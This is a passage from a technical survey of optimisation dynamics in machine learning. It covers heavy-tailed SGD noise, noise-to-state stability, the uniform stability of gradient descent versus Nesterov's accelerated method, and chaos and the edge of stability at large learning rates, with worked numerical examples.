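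Suppose two equally likely minibatches have ηλ = 0.5 and ηλ = 2.4. Full-batch gradient descent uses their average, 1.45, so its multiplier is −0.45 and it converges quickly. SGD's multipliers are 0.5 and −1.4. The mean of ln|A| is negative (−0.18), so SGD settles to a stationary distribution, but the mean squared multiplier is 1.105, which exceeds 1, so that distribution has infinite variance. The same was true of the earlier pair, ηλ = 0.5 and 2.5. Solving 0.5^α + 1.4^α = 2 gives a tail index of 1.47 for the new pair.

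Streaks of steep minibatches produce the large values. Twenty in a row have a probability of about one in a million, but they multiply the distance from the minimum by 837. A streak's probability falls exponentially with its length while the factor by which it multiplies the distance grows exponentially, so large deviations follow a power law. Deviations ten times as large are only about 29 times as rare. Most runs show nothing unusual, since the mean absolute multiplier is 0.95 and the long-run average distance from the minimum is at most 20 times the average size of B.

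Infinite variance shows up as a sample variance that keeps rising as runs are added, because any finite set of runs has a finite sample variance. With a tail index of 1.47, a hundred times as many settled runs typically give a sample variance about five times as large. Medians and other quantiles are more reliable. *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum* (2026) simulated momentum SGD with random curvature of infinite variance. Runs from three starting points settled at similar median distances from the minimum, with similar 5 to 95 per cent ranges.

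This account of SGD comes from two papers that appeared within days of each other in June 2020. One was the linear-regression study by Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues. For Gaussian inputs with curvature K in each of n directions and minibatches of size b, they found that the variance becomes infinite once the learning rate reaches

η = 2b / (K(n + b + 1))

This limit is low when there are many weights. With n = 100 and K = 1, full-batch descent is stable up to η = 2, but single-example SGD has infinite variance once η reaches 0.0196. Minibatches of ten raise the limit to 0.18.

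The other paper, *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020), covers a much wider class of problems and optimisers, including momentum and Adam. It separates three cases. The distribution of the weights has light tails if no step expands distances and the additive noise is light-tailed. It has power-law tails if some steps expand distances but the process contracts on average. The tails are also heavy if the additive noise is heavy-tailed. The power-law case doesn't require extreme data and can occur even with a finite dataset.

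Damek and Mentemeier (2024), in *Analysing heavy-tail properties of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, identified gaps in the proof by Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, supplied conditions that close them, and extended the results to examples drawn from a finite set. They also showed that the moment of order α grows in proportion to the number of steps, and that the tails after any fixed number of steps are lighter than in the limit. The variance is therefore infinite only in the limit, and a real run has a finite variance that may still be growing when training stops.

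### Heavy tails in real networks

There is better evidence for heavy-tailed gradients than for heavy-tailed weights. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) sampled the gradient noise while training nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text. The noise was heavy-tailed with various optimisers, and its expected size grew in proportion to the gradient. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) cites reports from 2019 onwards that a Gaussian describes gradient noise poorly. But noise that is far from Gaussian can still have finite variance, and with a finite dataset the variance at any fixed weights must be finite, because there are only finitely many possible minibatches. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Infinite Variance* (Blanchet, Mijatović and Yang, 2025) argues that the infinite-variance model is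 still useful in practice, because it should describe the errors of a run if the gradients seen in that run grow the way an infinite-variance sequence would.

The main evidence for the weights still comes from network experiments by Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues. In small fully connected networks, the estimated tail index of each layer fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as the theory predicts. In an 11-layer image network with 10 million weights, layers 2 to 8 followed the same pattern, but layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian. Thousands of repeat runs were impractical, so the researchers treated the weights within a layer as independent draws from one distribution. This is a serious weakness, because pooling weights whose Gaussian noise differs greatly in size can make a layer look heavy-tailed. The optimiser also affects the tail index. In a synthetic regression by the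 same researchers, replacing SGD with RMSProp, which rescales each gradient component by its recent size, raised most of the estimated tail indices to about 2, the Gaussian value.

Some later experiments are not evidence on this question because they add the heavy tails deliberately. For example, *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) multiplies the minibatch noise by a random factor drawn from a power law. The theory also has a gap, because Kesten's theorem requires the update to keep multiplying distances however far the weights have moved, while the quadratic approximation used to justify this holds only near a minimum. The mechanism is well established for linear regression, but infinite variance of the weights in large networks is a plausible extrapolation that nobody has measured directly.

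### Noise-to-state stability

ISS bounds the deviation by the largest disturbance, which is no help with Gaussian noise, since it has no largest value. Noise-to-state stability (NSS) uses the covariance of the noise instead and allows a small probability of failure. For every ε between 0 and 1, it requires a bound of the form

P[ size of x(t) ≤ β(starting size, t) + γ(noise covariance) ] ≥ 1 − ε

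at every time t. As in ISS, β fades with time and γ rises from zero with the noise. The bound may depend on ε. It also applies to each time separately, so a long run can satisfy it and still leave the region now and then.

*Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* shows that for gradient descent in continuous time, the guarantees depend on the steepness of the loss in the same way as for ISS, at least when the gradient doesn't change too abruptly. If the steepness increases without limit, gradient descent has NSS. If the steepness may level off, there is a bound only for noise below some covariance. Logistic regression gets this weaker guarantee when no boundary separates the two labels perfectly. If the steepness is merely positive, gradient descent has integral NSS, the counterpart of integral ISS.

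The loss ½ log(1+x²) is again an example of the last case. Under Gaussian noise of variance s² per unit of time, its stationary density is proportional to (1+x²)^(−1/s²). The variance is finite for s² below 2/3. From 2/3 up to 2, the weight still settles into a stationary distribution, but its variance is infinite. From 2 upwards, there is no stationary distribution. Additive Gaussian noise can therefore produce heavy tails if the gradient is too weak far from the minimum. NSS controls probabilities rather than variances, so the variance can be infinite even when an NSS bound holds.

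### Smaller steps, larger batches and decay

The usual remedies for noise in training affect each kind of noise differently, and a smaller or decaying learning rate can make iterate noise worse.

| Noise | Smaller learning rate η | Larger batch b | Decaying learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive minibatch noise, finite variance | Variance falls roughly in proportion to η | Variance falls as 1/b | Variance goes to zero |
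| Iterate noise | Variance rises roughly as 1/η | No effect | Variance rises |
| Random curvature | Tail index rises, and variance is finite below a threshold | Same | Training leaves the heavy-tailed regime |
| Gradient noise of infinite variance, tail index α | Typical error falls as η^(1 − 1/α), but variance stays infinite | Large errors become rarer by a factor b^(α − 1) | Typical error goes to zero, but variance stays infinite |

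Small changes to training can reduce the effects of random curvature. In the two-minibatch example, lowering the learning rate by 4 per cent reduces the mean squared multiplier to 0.985, which makes the variance finite. Halving the learning rate gives multipliers of 0.75 and −0.2, so neither minibatch expands distances any more. Averaging two independent minibatches per step at the original learning rate raises the tail index from 1.47 to about 4.

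Gradient noise with infinite variance is harder to suppress, because a single update gives the weights infinite variance, whatever the learning rate. Blanchet and colleagues proved the rate shown in the table for the typical error. At α = 1.5, a learning rate 100 times smaller reduces this error only 4.6-fold, compared with tenfold for noise of finite variance. *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) works out how often large errors occur. A large error here usually comes from one huge gradient whose effect has not yet faded, whereas under random curvature it comes from a streak of updates. At α = 1.5, the theory predicts that batches of 4 and 16 reduce the probability of a large error to a half and a quarter of its original value, and simulations gave 0.487 and 0.252. Li, Lei and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian to the same noise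 and used it to predict the loss that one run in a thousand exceeds. The predictions were too low by factors of about 37 to 120, and were furthest off at the smallest learning rate.

Decaying the learning rate removes the noise but also stops the weights from returning to the minimum. If the learning rate at step t is 0.1/t, a million steps remove only about 0.14 per cent of an existing displacement in a direction of curvature 0.001. Any spread built up in flat directions before the decay therefore stays almost unchanged. In *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), decaying the learning rate and averaging the weights over time both led to convergence to the optimum, but more slowly than plain SGD with a constant learning rate reached its stationary distribution.

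## Measuring the effect of one changed starting point or training example

One way to measure sensitivity is to train twice, changing only the starting weights or a single training example and keeping everything else the same, including the order of the minibatches. This is simpler than studying noise, which disturbs training at every step. For convex losses, theorists have worked out how far apart the two runs can end up. Plain gradient descent keeps them fairly close. Nesterov's accelerated version converges faster, but on some losses it amplifies the change exponentially.

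### From one replaced example to the test loss

Training is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any example by at most ε. This also limits the expected gap between training and test loss, as a comparison of two models shows. One model is trained on a dataset that contains an example z, and the other on the same dataset with z replaced by a fresh example from the same source. The first model's loss on z counts towards its training loss. Because z was not in the second model's training data, that model's loss on z is, on average, the test loss. Uniform stability means these two losses differ by at most ε in expectation, so the training and test losses also differ by at most ε in expectation.

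To find ε for SGD, Hardt and colleagues follow the distance between two runs whose datasets of n examples differ in one place. Suppose the loss is convex, its curvature never exceeds K, no example's gradient is longer than G, and the learning rate η is at most 2/K. When a step uses an example that both datasets share, the distance can't increase. With probability 1/n the step uses the replaced example, and the two different gradients push the runs apart by at most 2ηG. After T steps the expected distance is therefore at most 2ηGT/n, and the loss on any example changes by at most G times that:

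ε ≤ 2ηG²T/n

With η = 0.01, G = 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound after ten passes through the data (500,000 single-example steps) is 0.2. Full-batch gradient descent obeys the same bound because each of its steps adds a difference of at most 2ηG/n. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) shows that a linear loss reaches this bound.

If the loss is convex and smooth and the data stay the same, two runs that start δ apart never move further apart than δ. Attia and Koren (2021), in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, call this initialisation stability and measure it by the largest final distance between runs that start at most δ apart. If a convex loss has kinks, as the absolute error does, the distance can grow to δ + 2ηG√T. With η = 0.01, G = 1 and T = 10,000 steps, two runs with almost identical starting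 points can end 2 units apart.

Without convexity, the argument gives a much weaker bound. A step on a shared example can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηK, and these factors compound. With ηK = 0.1, the worst case after 1,000 steps is a factor of more than 10⁴¹. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a useful bound by shrinking the learning rate in proportion to 1/t, so that the product of these factors grows only as a power of T. They also use the fact that SGD has at most an m/n chance of sampling the replaced example in its first m steps, so the steps are usually small by the time the runs separate. Their bound allows the number of steps to grow slightly faster than n.

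### The price of converging faster

A model's expected test loss exceeds the best achievable by at most ε plus the gap between the training loss reached and its minimum. Chen and colleagues point out that n examples carry limited information, so for smooth convex losses the worst case of this sum is at least of order 1/√n for any algorithm. An algorithm whose sensitivity grows as s(T)/n therefore can't be guaranteed to converge faster than 1/s(T). Gradient descent has a sensitivity of order T/n and converges as 1/T.

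Nesterov's method converges as 1/T², the best possible rate on smooth convex losses for a method that uses only gradients. Its sensitivity must therefore grow at least as fast as T²/n. Chen and colleagues proved that for quadratic losses it grows no faster, with a bound of 4ηG²T²/n. On the linear loss, replacing one example separates two Nesterov runs 13 times as far as two gradient descent runs after 100 steps.

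If the sensitivity of Nesterov's method grows as T²/n over T steps on n examples, while its training error shrinks as 1/T², the two are equal at T = n^(1/4). With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, it would then need about 10 steps to reach the accuracy that gradient descent reaches in about 100. Both methods should stop at those points, because further steps would add more sensitivity than they remove training error. In a simulated logistic regression with 200 weights and 2,000 examples, the gap between the test and training error of Nesterov's method did grow, and the sum of the sensitivity and training error terms followed the test error well.

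Chen and colleagues conjectured that the T²/n bound holds for every smooth convex loss. They had some evidence from logistic regression, whose loss is convex but not quadratic. They took 500 records from a breast cancer dataset, replaced one, trained on both versions and measured the distance between the weights, averaging over 50 repeats. On a log-log plot, the distance grew with slope 1 for gradient descent, SGD and Polyak's momentum (heavy ball), and with slope 2 for Nesterov's method, as the quadratic theory predicts.

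Attia and Koren disproved the conjecture by proving that, on some smooth convex losses, the sensitivity of Nesterov's method to its starting point and to a single training example grows exponentially with T.

### Three steps that multiply an error by 1.71

Nesterov's method first moves the weights a little further in the direction of their last step, then takes a gradient step from there:

y(t) = x(t) + β(x(t) − x(t−1))

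x(t+1) = y(t) − η∇L(y(t))

Take a single weight and let d(t) be the gap between two runs. Subtracting one run from the other gives

d(t+1) = A(t)·[(1 + β) d(t) − β d(t−1)]

where A(t) = 1 − ηλ(t) and λ(t) is the average curvature between the two runs' values of y. With η = 1/K, the curvature factor A is 1 where the loss is straight and 0 where it curves as steeply as allowed.

On a quadratic loss, A is the same at every step, and Attia and Koren show that a starting error δ grows to at most 4Tδ. On other convex losses, A can change from step to step. Attia and Koren's example fixes β at 0.9 and cycles A through 0, 1, 1.

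Start with a gap of d just before a steep step has closed it, so that the current gap is 0 and the previous one was d. The next three steps are:

| Curvature factor | Calculation | New gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1 | 1.9 × 0 − 0.9d | −0.9d |
| A = 1 | 1.9 × (−0.9d) − 0.9 × 0 | −1.71d |
| A = 0 | 0 × (…) | 0 |

The current gap is 0 again, but the previous gap is now −1.71d. Each cycle multiplies the error by 1.71 and reverses its sign. Ten cycles (30 steps) multiply it by about 210, and thirty cycles by nearly ten million.

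The steep step brings both runs to the same position but at different speeds, because the run that was behind had further to travel. Momentum keeps 0.9 of the speed difference in the first flat step and 0.81 in the second, for a total of 1.71, so by the next steep step the run that was behind is ahead by more than it had been behind. Gradient descent carries no speed from one step to the next, so its gap is only multiplied by A, which never exceeds 1 here.

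Checking each step separately would miss this growth. The matrix that advances the current and previous gaps has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9 in a flat step, and 0 and 0 in a steep one. None exceeds 1, but the product of the three matrices has an eigenvalue of −1.71. The growth therefore continues for as long as the cycle does, unlike transient growth under a fixed matrix, which eventually dies away.

### A convex loss that produces the cycle

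A hand-picked sequence of curvatures proves little unless some loss function produces it. Attia and Koren construct such a loss by following two runs of Nesterov's method, with its usual momentum of (t−1)/(t+2), and adding curvature where the runs are.

The construction begins with a loss of constant slope −G, on which both runs accelerate to the right and the gap between them persists. At a chosen step, the loss has its maximum curvature K on the interval between the two runs and is straight everywhere else. This makes the slope steeper for the run behind than for the run in front. The run behind therefore gets a stronger push, overtakes the other and pulls away along the next straight stretch. After another 10/(ηK) steps, the loss bends again between the runs. The gap at least triples from one bend to the next. By then the runs are moving so fast that they clear each bend in a single step,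 so no bend affects them twice.

Each bend reduces the slope's steepness by a small amount proportional to the gap. The bends stop before the slope has lost half its steepness, and a final curve then brings the loss down to a plateau. The resulting loss function is convex, with a minimum and curvature at most K. Attia and Koren prove that the gap grows exponentially at a rate proportional to ηK until it reaches at least G/(3K), then stays at or above that value.

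With G, K and η all equal to 1, a starting difference of 10⁻⁶ grows to at least a third after about 172 steps. A difference of 10⁻¹² takes about 310 steps to reach that size, so greater precision in the starting point only delays the separation. No finite gain bounds the amplification for every loss in this class as the number of steps, T, grows. A proven upper bound grows as 3^T, so the amplification can be no worse than exponential.

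The loss is constructed specifically for each case, with bends whose positions depend on the learning rate, the starting point and the size of the perturbation. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for smooth convex losses, but it doesn't predict how Nesterov's method behaves on a typical one. The breast cancer experiment is still good evidence about that problem, but it was weak evidence for a claim about all convex losses because a measurement on one dataset can't reveal the worst case.

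### Equal losses at different weights

Both runs in the construction reach the minimum loss at the rate guaranteed by Nesterov's theorem. They can still end at different points on the plateau, because every point there is a minimum and the theorem bounds the loss but not the position of the weights. Attia and Koren use this distinction between loss and weights to reconcile their result with earlier work by Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov, who measured the training loss and found a much milder build-up of errors in the accelerated method.

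A run's position on the plateau matters if it changes the loss on individual examples. To extend their result to uniform stability, Attia and Koren construct a dataset in which nearly every example has the loss just described. Two other examples have losses −Gw and +Gw, where w is the weight. These cancel in the average, so moving along the plateau leaves the training loss unchanged but raises the loss on one of the two and lowers it on the other. The last example, which they replace, has zero loss everywhere. Its replacement gives the weight a push of order 1/n in the first step and has no effect afterwards. From then on, the runs with and without the replacement behave as if they had started at slightly different points.

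With 50,000 training examples and η = 1/K, replacing one of them changes the loss on some example by at least G²/(3K) after about 625 steps. For gradient descent, the change after the same number of steps is at most 0.025 G²/K. Ten times as much data would delay the effect by only about 92 steps, because the number of steps needed grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples.

The final gap disappears if the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some m > 0 everywhere. There is then one minimum and no plateau. Attia and Koren argue that two runs that both converge must end up close to that minimum, and so close to each other, after a number of steps that grows only with log(1/δ). The gap may still grow along the way. Replacing an example moves the minimum, but by at most 2G/(mn), so this effect levels off instead of growing with T. A small m gives little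 protection. With G = 1, n = 50,000 and m = 10⁻⁶, the minimum could move by as much as 40 units.

### Accelerated methods that are also stable

Attia and Koren left open whether any method could have both the 1/T² rate and a sensitivity of only T²/n. A year later they found one that does, up to logarithmic factors. Attia and Koren (2022), in *Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization*, obtain it by adding strong convexity and gradually taking it away:

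1. Add the penalty (m/2)·|w − w(0)|² to the training loss, where w(0) is the starting point. The minimum of the penalised loss is now insensitive to any single example.
2. Run the accelerated method, restarting it several times, until the weights are very close to that minimum. Replacing an example then changes the loss on any example by at most 6G²/(mn).
3. Halve m and continue from the current weights.

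Strong convexity lets step 2 finish in about √(K/m) iterations, times a logarithmic factor, so after T iterations m has fallen to roughly K/T². Substituting this into the bound in step 2 gives a sensitivity of order T²/n. The remaining penalty distorts the training loss in proportion to m, which is of order 1/T².

The same procedure works for any base method with a known convergence rate on smooth convex losses. Its proof relies on each stage ending near a stable minimum and doesn't track the gap through the accelerated steps, so the procedure outputs weights only from the ends of stages. The user must supply K, G and an upper bound on the distance from the starting point to a minimum, which are rarely known for a neural network. The argument also relies on Euclidean distance. For other distances, Attia and Koren give a separate algorithm that converges only as 1/T with a sensitivity of T/n.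 *Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) studies the problem of finding a general conversion for those distances.

A simpler remedy is to use momentum only early in training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) describes a variant of SGD that does this to promote stability. In the 1.71 example, switching momentum off would stop the growth at once, but training would then converge more slowly.

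### Separating the injected error from the gain

The bounds so far combine how much a replaced example changes the gradient with how the optimiser responds to that change. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, separates the two by treating the replaced example as a disturbance, much as ISS treats an error in the gradient.

Let Δ be the difference between the weights of the two runs. Their gradients differ partly because the weights differ and partly because the datasets do. The second part is the injected error e, the difference between the two datasets' gradients at the same weights. It is at most 2G/n in size. The change in the loss on any example is then at most

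G × (2G/n) × gain

where the gain is the largest possible Δ divided by the largest e. More data reduces the injected error, but the gain depends on the optimiser and on the range of curvatures it meets.

To bound the gain, Fabiani looks for a quadratic function V(Δ), at least as large as |Δ|², that acts like a store of energy. At every step it must satisfy

V(next Δ) ≤ ρ² V(Δ) + c·|e|²

for some ρ < 1 and some c. The stored energy then fades by a fixed fraction per step while the injected error adds a limited amount, so the gain is at most √(c/(1 − ρ²)). This inequality is the certificate. It has to hold for every loss whose curvature lies between m and K. For a given ρ, finding the best V is a convex problem that standard software can solve, and a search over ρ does the rest.

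For gradient descent with curvatures between 1 and 10 and η = 0.1, one step turns Δ into aΔ − 0.1e, where e is the gradient error and a lies between 0 and 0.9. Then V = Δ² satisfies V(next Δ) ≤ 0.9 V(Δ) + 0.1e², so the gain is at most √(0.1/0.1) = 1. No smaller bound holds, because a constant gradient error e shifts the minimum of ½x² by e.

With momentum, V has to cover the previous weights as well as the current ones. Fabiani's example is heavy ball with β = 0.25 and ηλ = 0.75, where both eigenvalues have size 0.5 but a single step can lengthen the vector of current and previous gaps by up to 12 per cent. An argument that requires the ordinary distance to shrink at every step therefore fails, but a suitable V exists and the gain is finite. *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (Li and Daescu, 2026) uses similar tools for strongly convex quadratic losses. Fabiani's approach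 keeps the injected error separate and isn't restricted to optimisers.

Fabiani compared the three methods at the same settings, with η = 0.1 and curvatures from 1 to 10. When the momentum β is low, the certified gains of heavy ball and Nesterov's method are close to that of gradient descent. As β increases, the gains rise quickly and ρ approaches 1, so the effects of the replaced example last longer. When β is high enough, no certificate exists, and this happens at a lower β for heavy ball than for Nesterov's method. Maps of the certified gain after 50 steps, across many combinations of η and β, show the same pattern.

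The three-step cycle explains why Nesterov's method must also lose its certificate. At η = 0.1, curvatures of 10, 1 and 1 give factors of 0, 0.9 and 0.9. With β = 0.9, each cycle multiplies the gap by 1.39, so no V can satisfy the inequality. With β = 0.52, the standard setting for this range of curvatures, each cycle multiplies the gap by 0.64. A missing certificate doesn't prove that training is unstable, because the inequality has to cover every sequence of curvatures in the range, including sequences that no single loss would produce. A more complicated V might also succeed where a quadratic one fails.

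Fabiani also plotted the certified gain against the worst-case convergence rate on quadratic losses. Settings with similar convergence rates could have very different gains, so anyone choosing a momentum setting has to check both the convergence rate and the gain. Nesterov's method converged faster than gradient descent and kept a moderate gain over a wide range of β, whereas the gain of heavy ball rose steeply. The lowest gains came from conservative settings that converged slowly.

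In a last experiment, Fabiani tested the split on a learned controller instead of an optimiser. Fabiani trained a small nonlinear correction to a feedback controller on n examples, with n between 25 and 1,000, and replaced one example at a time. The largest change in the controller's output fell roughly as 1/n. The difference between the controlled system's states after 40 steps fell at the same rate, as it should if the gain doesn't depend on n.

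## Checking for chaos at large learning rates

When the loss is a parabola, gradient descent with too large a learning rate moves the weight further from the minimum at every step, and the rising loss makes the problem easy to see. Chaos is harder to detect because the weights and the loss stay bounded. It occurs when the training map pushes nearby weights apart but brings back any weight that moves too far away. The gap between two runs that start close together then grows exponentially until it is about as wide as the region that contains them.

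### A map that triples errors

The loss (u² − 1)²/4 has a single weight u, minima at −1 and 1, and a hump of height ¼ between them. Its slope is u³ − u, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 2 is

u → u − 2(u³ − u) = 3u − 2u³

Writing u = √2 sin θ, and using the identity sin 3θ = 3 sin θ − 4 sin³ θ, turns this into

θ → 3θ

However large the angle becomes, its sine keeps u between −√2 and √2. A run that starts outside this range diverges. Within the range, an error in the angle triples at every step, so an error of 10⁻⁶ reaches order one in about 13 steps. Reducing the initial error to 10⁻¹² delays this by only 13 more steps. Double-precision arithmetic has a rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so after about 34 steps a computed trajectory bears no relation to the exact one.

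One step multiplies a small error in the weight itself by |3 − 6u²|, which ranges from 0 to 9. About one step in eight shrinks the error. The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of this factor over a long run, which is ln 3, or 1.10.

The loss equals ¼cos²(2θ), which averages 1/8 for almost every starting point. A plot of the loss smoothed over a few hundred steps would look like a flat line at half the height of the hump. The loss is bounded but not minimised, so we can't tell from this example whether successful training can also be chaotic.

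### The edge of stability

The edge of stability, which Cohen, Kaur and colleagues documented in 2021 across many networks and datasets, is the natural place to look for chaos in successful training. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) point out that a run takes time to settle into this regime. When the sharpness first reaches 2/η, the gradient spikes repeatedly, and the loss and sharpness fluctuate with it. The oscillation becomes regular only later.

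Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness climbs in the first place, but there is an explanation for the level it reaches. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, starts from an exact formula for one step of gradient descent. If d is the step and r is the average curvature along it (weighted towards its start), the loss changes by −½|d|²(2/η − r). Adding this up over a run gives

Σ |d|² (2/η − r) = 2 × (starting loss − final loss)

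The right-hand side is finite, so if the run keeps taking sizeable steps and the sum of |d|² grows without limit, the curvature along the steps must average 2/η. For example, if the loss falls from 2.3 to 0 and the squared steps add up to 1,000, the weighted average is within 0.005 of 2/η.

In a run that converges normally, the curvature can stay well below the limit of 2/η. On ½x² with η = 0.1, the curvature is 1 and the limit is 20. The squared steps from x = 1 add up to only 0.053. The identity also holds for chaotic runs. In the tripling map, the curvature along the steps averages 1, exactly 2/η. An average of 2/η therefore can't distinguish chaos from regular oscillation.

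The oscillation then brings the sharpness back down, as it did in the image classifier trained at η = 0.01. When consecutive steps land on opposite sides of a valley, each at distance q from its floor, the two slopes across the valley cancel, but the average of the two gradients contains an extra term, ½q² times the gradient of the sharpness. Descent therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and does so faster when the swings are wider. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) called this feedback self-stabilisation. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares it to a mass in an elastic well whose walls soften when the mass swings hard.

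The same averaging explains how training makes progress while a few directions oscillate. The midpoint between two consecutive sets of weights moves by exactly η times the average of their gradients. The two gradients point opposite ways and largely cancel along the oscillating directions, but they are nearly equal along the others, so the midpoint keeps moving downhill.

Steady pushes cancel in a similar way. Litman proved that if a weight's multiplier stays between −1 and 0, a constant push p in the gradient displaces the weight by at most ηp, however long the push lasts. Independent random pushes don't cancel this way, and their variance accumulates as fast at a multiplier of −1 as at 1.

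Two theories replace the oscillating path with a smooth one. The central flow of Cohen, Damian and colleagues is a differential equation for the time-averaged weights that holds the sharpness at 2/η. Rod flow tracks the midpoint and size of the swing, because a first-order differential equation can't represent a swing that changes sign at every step. Regis and Chewi show that central flow is an approximation to rod flow. In their experiments, the two were about equally accurate on neural networks, and rod flow was more accurate on simple losses.

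For the loss 11x² − 2x⁴ with η = 0.1, the curvature at the minimum x = 0 is 22, above the stability limit of 20, but it decreases further out. The swings therefore stop growing, and gradient descent ends up jumping between −0.5 and 0.5. The curvature is 16 at these two points and averages exactly 20 along the step between them. Each step multiplies a small error by −0.6, so this oscillation is stable even though the minimum isn't.

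Whether an oscillation of this kind is stable depends on the higher derivatives of the loss L. With one weight, stability requires 3(L‴)² > L″L⁗ at the minimum, where the primes count derivatives. The double well meets this condition, since 108 > 12. The loss ½x² + ¼x⁴, which gets steeper away from its minimum, does not. Gradient descent on it diverges once the learning rate passes the limit.

*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends this analysis to networks with a continuous set of minima. The weights oscillate across the set while drifting along it towards lower sharpness. Gan proves that a run with η exactly at the limit converges if it starts close enough to a minimum that meets a generalised version of the derivative condition. The proof also assumes that there is a single steepest direction, that every flat direction runs along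 the set of minima, and that the sharpness changes along the set. It is still not known why practical networks should meet the derivative condition.

These theories concern plain gradient descent, and even the limit is less certain for other optimisers. *The Road Taken* (2026) compared several optimisers on a fully connected image network and found that the measured edge deviated systematically from the limits derived for quadratic losses.

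### Estimating a Lyapunov exponent

A direct test for chaos measures the gap between runs. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, used this procedure:

1. Fix the learning rate and draw random starting weights.
2. Make several copies, adding a random number between −10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸ to each weight.
3. Train the original and the copies on the same data, recording the sum of the absolute differences between their weights after each step.
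4. Plot the logarithm of the average distance against the number of steps, and measure the slope before the curve levels off.
5. Repeat from other starting points and average the slopes.

They trained on full batches. If training uses minibatches, the original and its copies must receive the same ones. The exponents of Chemnitz and colleagues also apply to this setting.

Including the level part of the curve makes the estimate too low. In the tripling map, an error of 10⁻⁶ grows at a rate of about 1.10 at first, but the average rate over 100 steps is only about 0.14. Single precision is also too coarse for a perturbation of 10⁻⁸ to numbers near 0.1, because it rounds them to multiples of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Double precision is safer.

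Exponential growth can also occur without chaos. In the double well with η = 0.1, the gap between runs started at 10⁻⁶ and −10⁻⁶ grows by 10 per cent a step for well over 100 steps, until the runs settle in different minima. The plot has a clean slope of 0.095, but the growth comes from the negative curvature at the top of the hump, and new errors die out once the runs have settled. The sharpness never exceeds 2, a tenth of the limit. Repeating the test with fresh perturbations later in training would rule this out.

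Another method avoids the levelling-off. It follows an infinitesimal perturbation v, replacing it at each step with v − ηHv, where H is the Hessian at the current weights. It records the logarithm of v's new length, then rescales v to length 1. The average of these logarithms estimates the largest exponent. Software can compute Hv without building the whole Hessian. Farid followed six perturbations at once, making them perpendicular again after each step, to estimate the six largest exponents.

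### Fast training near the onset of sensitivity

Jiménez-González and colleagues applied their procedure to a network with 64 hidden units and about 51,000 weights, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They used 50 starting points, with five perturbed copies of each. At a learning rate of 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps in the run they show in detail. The average exponent over all starting points was about 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at each step.

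Exponential growth was absent at low learning rates and became widespread between about 1 and 10. The network reached 90 per cent test accuracy in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point had a positive exponent. At 20 it learned nothing useful. The pattern also appeared in deeper networks, in a convolutional network, with other activation functions and on two other datasets.

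So exponential sensitivity and successful training can coexist, at least early in a run. The evidence that sensitivity speeds up training is weaker. Larger steps also move the parameters further, so the fastest learning rate might lie just below the point where training fails even if sensitivity did not help. An experiment would have to vary the sensitivity at a fixed learning rate to separate the two explanations.

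The growth also lasted only for the first few dozen steps, and Jiménez-González and colleagues call it a chaotic transient. At the largest learning rates, the sharpness later approached 2/η. Because the perturbations were made at the random starting weights, negative curvature there could explain some of the growth. In spawn-and-perturb experiments, which can start from a partly trained network, the distance between the weights does not grow exponentially.

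The same group returned to this network in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026). They reduced the weights at each step to a single number, chosen to preserve the distances between steps as well as possible. The exponent estimated from these numbers was close to the original, so the divergence can still be detected after heavy compression.

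### When high sharpness does not mean chaos

Measuring sharpness takes less compute than training perturbed copies, so one might try to infer chaos from sharpness alone. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue that a perturbation along the steepest direction grows when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and that if such growth holds on average along the run, the Lyapunov exponent is positive. They also cite a 2025 paper by Ly and Gong as showing that sharpness staying at the edge is enough to cause chaos.

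The double well at other learning rates is a good test of this argument. Farid mapped its behaviour, as did Jiménez-González and colleagues. The curvature at each minimum is 2, which exceeds the limit for every learning rate above 1.

| Learning rate | Long-run behaviour | Small errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | Converges to a minimum | Shrink |
| 1 to 1.24 | Jumps between two points | Shrink |
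| 1.24 to about 1.31 | Cycles through 4, 8 or more points | Shrink |
| About 1.31 to 2 | Mostly irregular, with some stable cycles | Mostly grow |
| 2 | Tripling map | Triple on average |
| Above 2 | Diverges from almost every start | Grow |

At η = 1.1 the limit is 1.82. The weight alternates between 0.81 and 1.12, where the curvatures are 0.99 and 2.74, so the average sharpness is 1.86, which is above the limit. But the multipliers at the two points are −0.09 and −2.01, and their product is 0.18, so errors shrink by 82 per cent every two steps and the exponent is −0.86. With a single weight, whether errors grow or shrink depends on the average of ln|1 − ηλ|, which can be negative even when the average of λ is above the limit.

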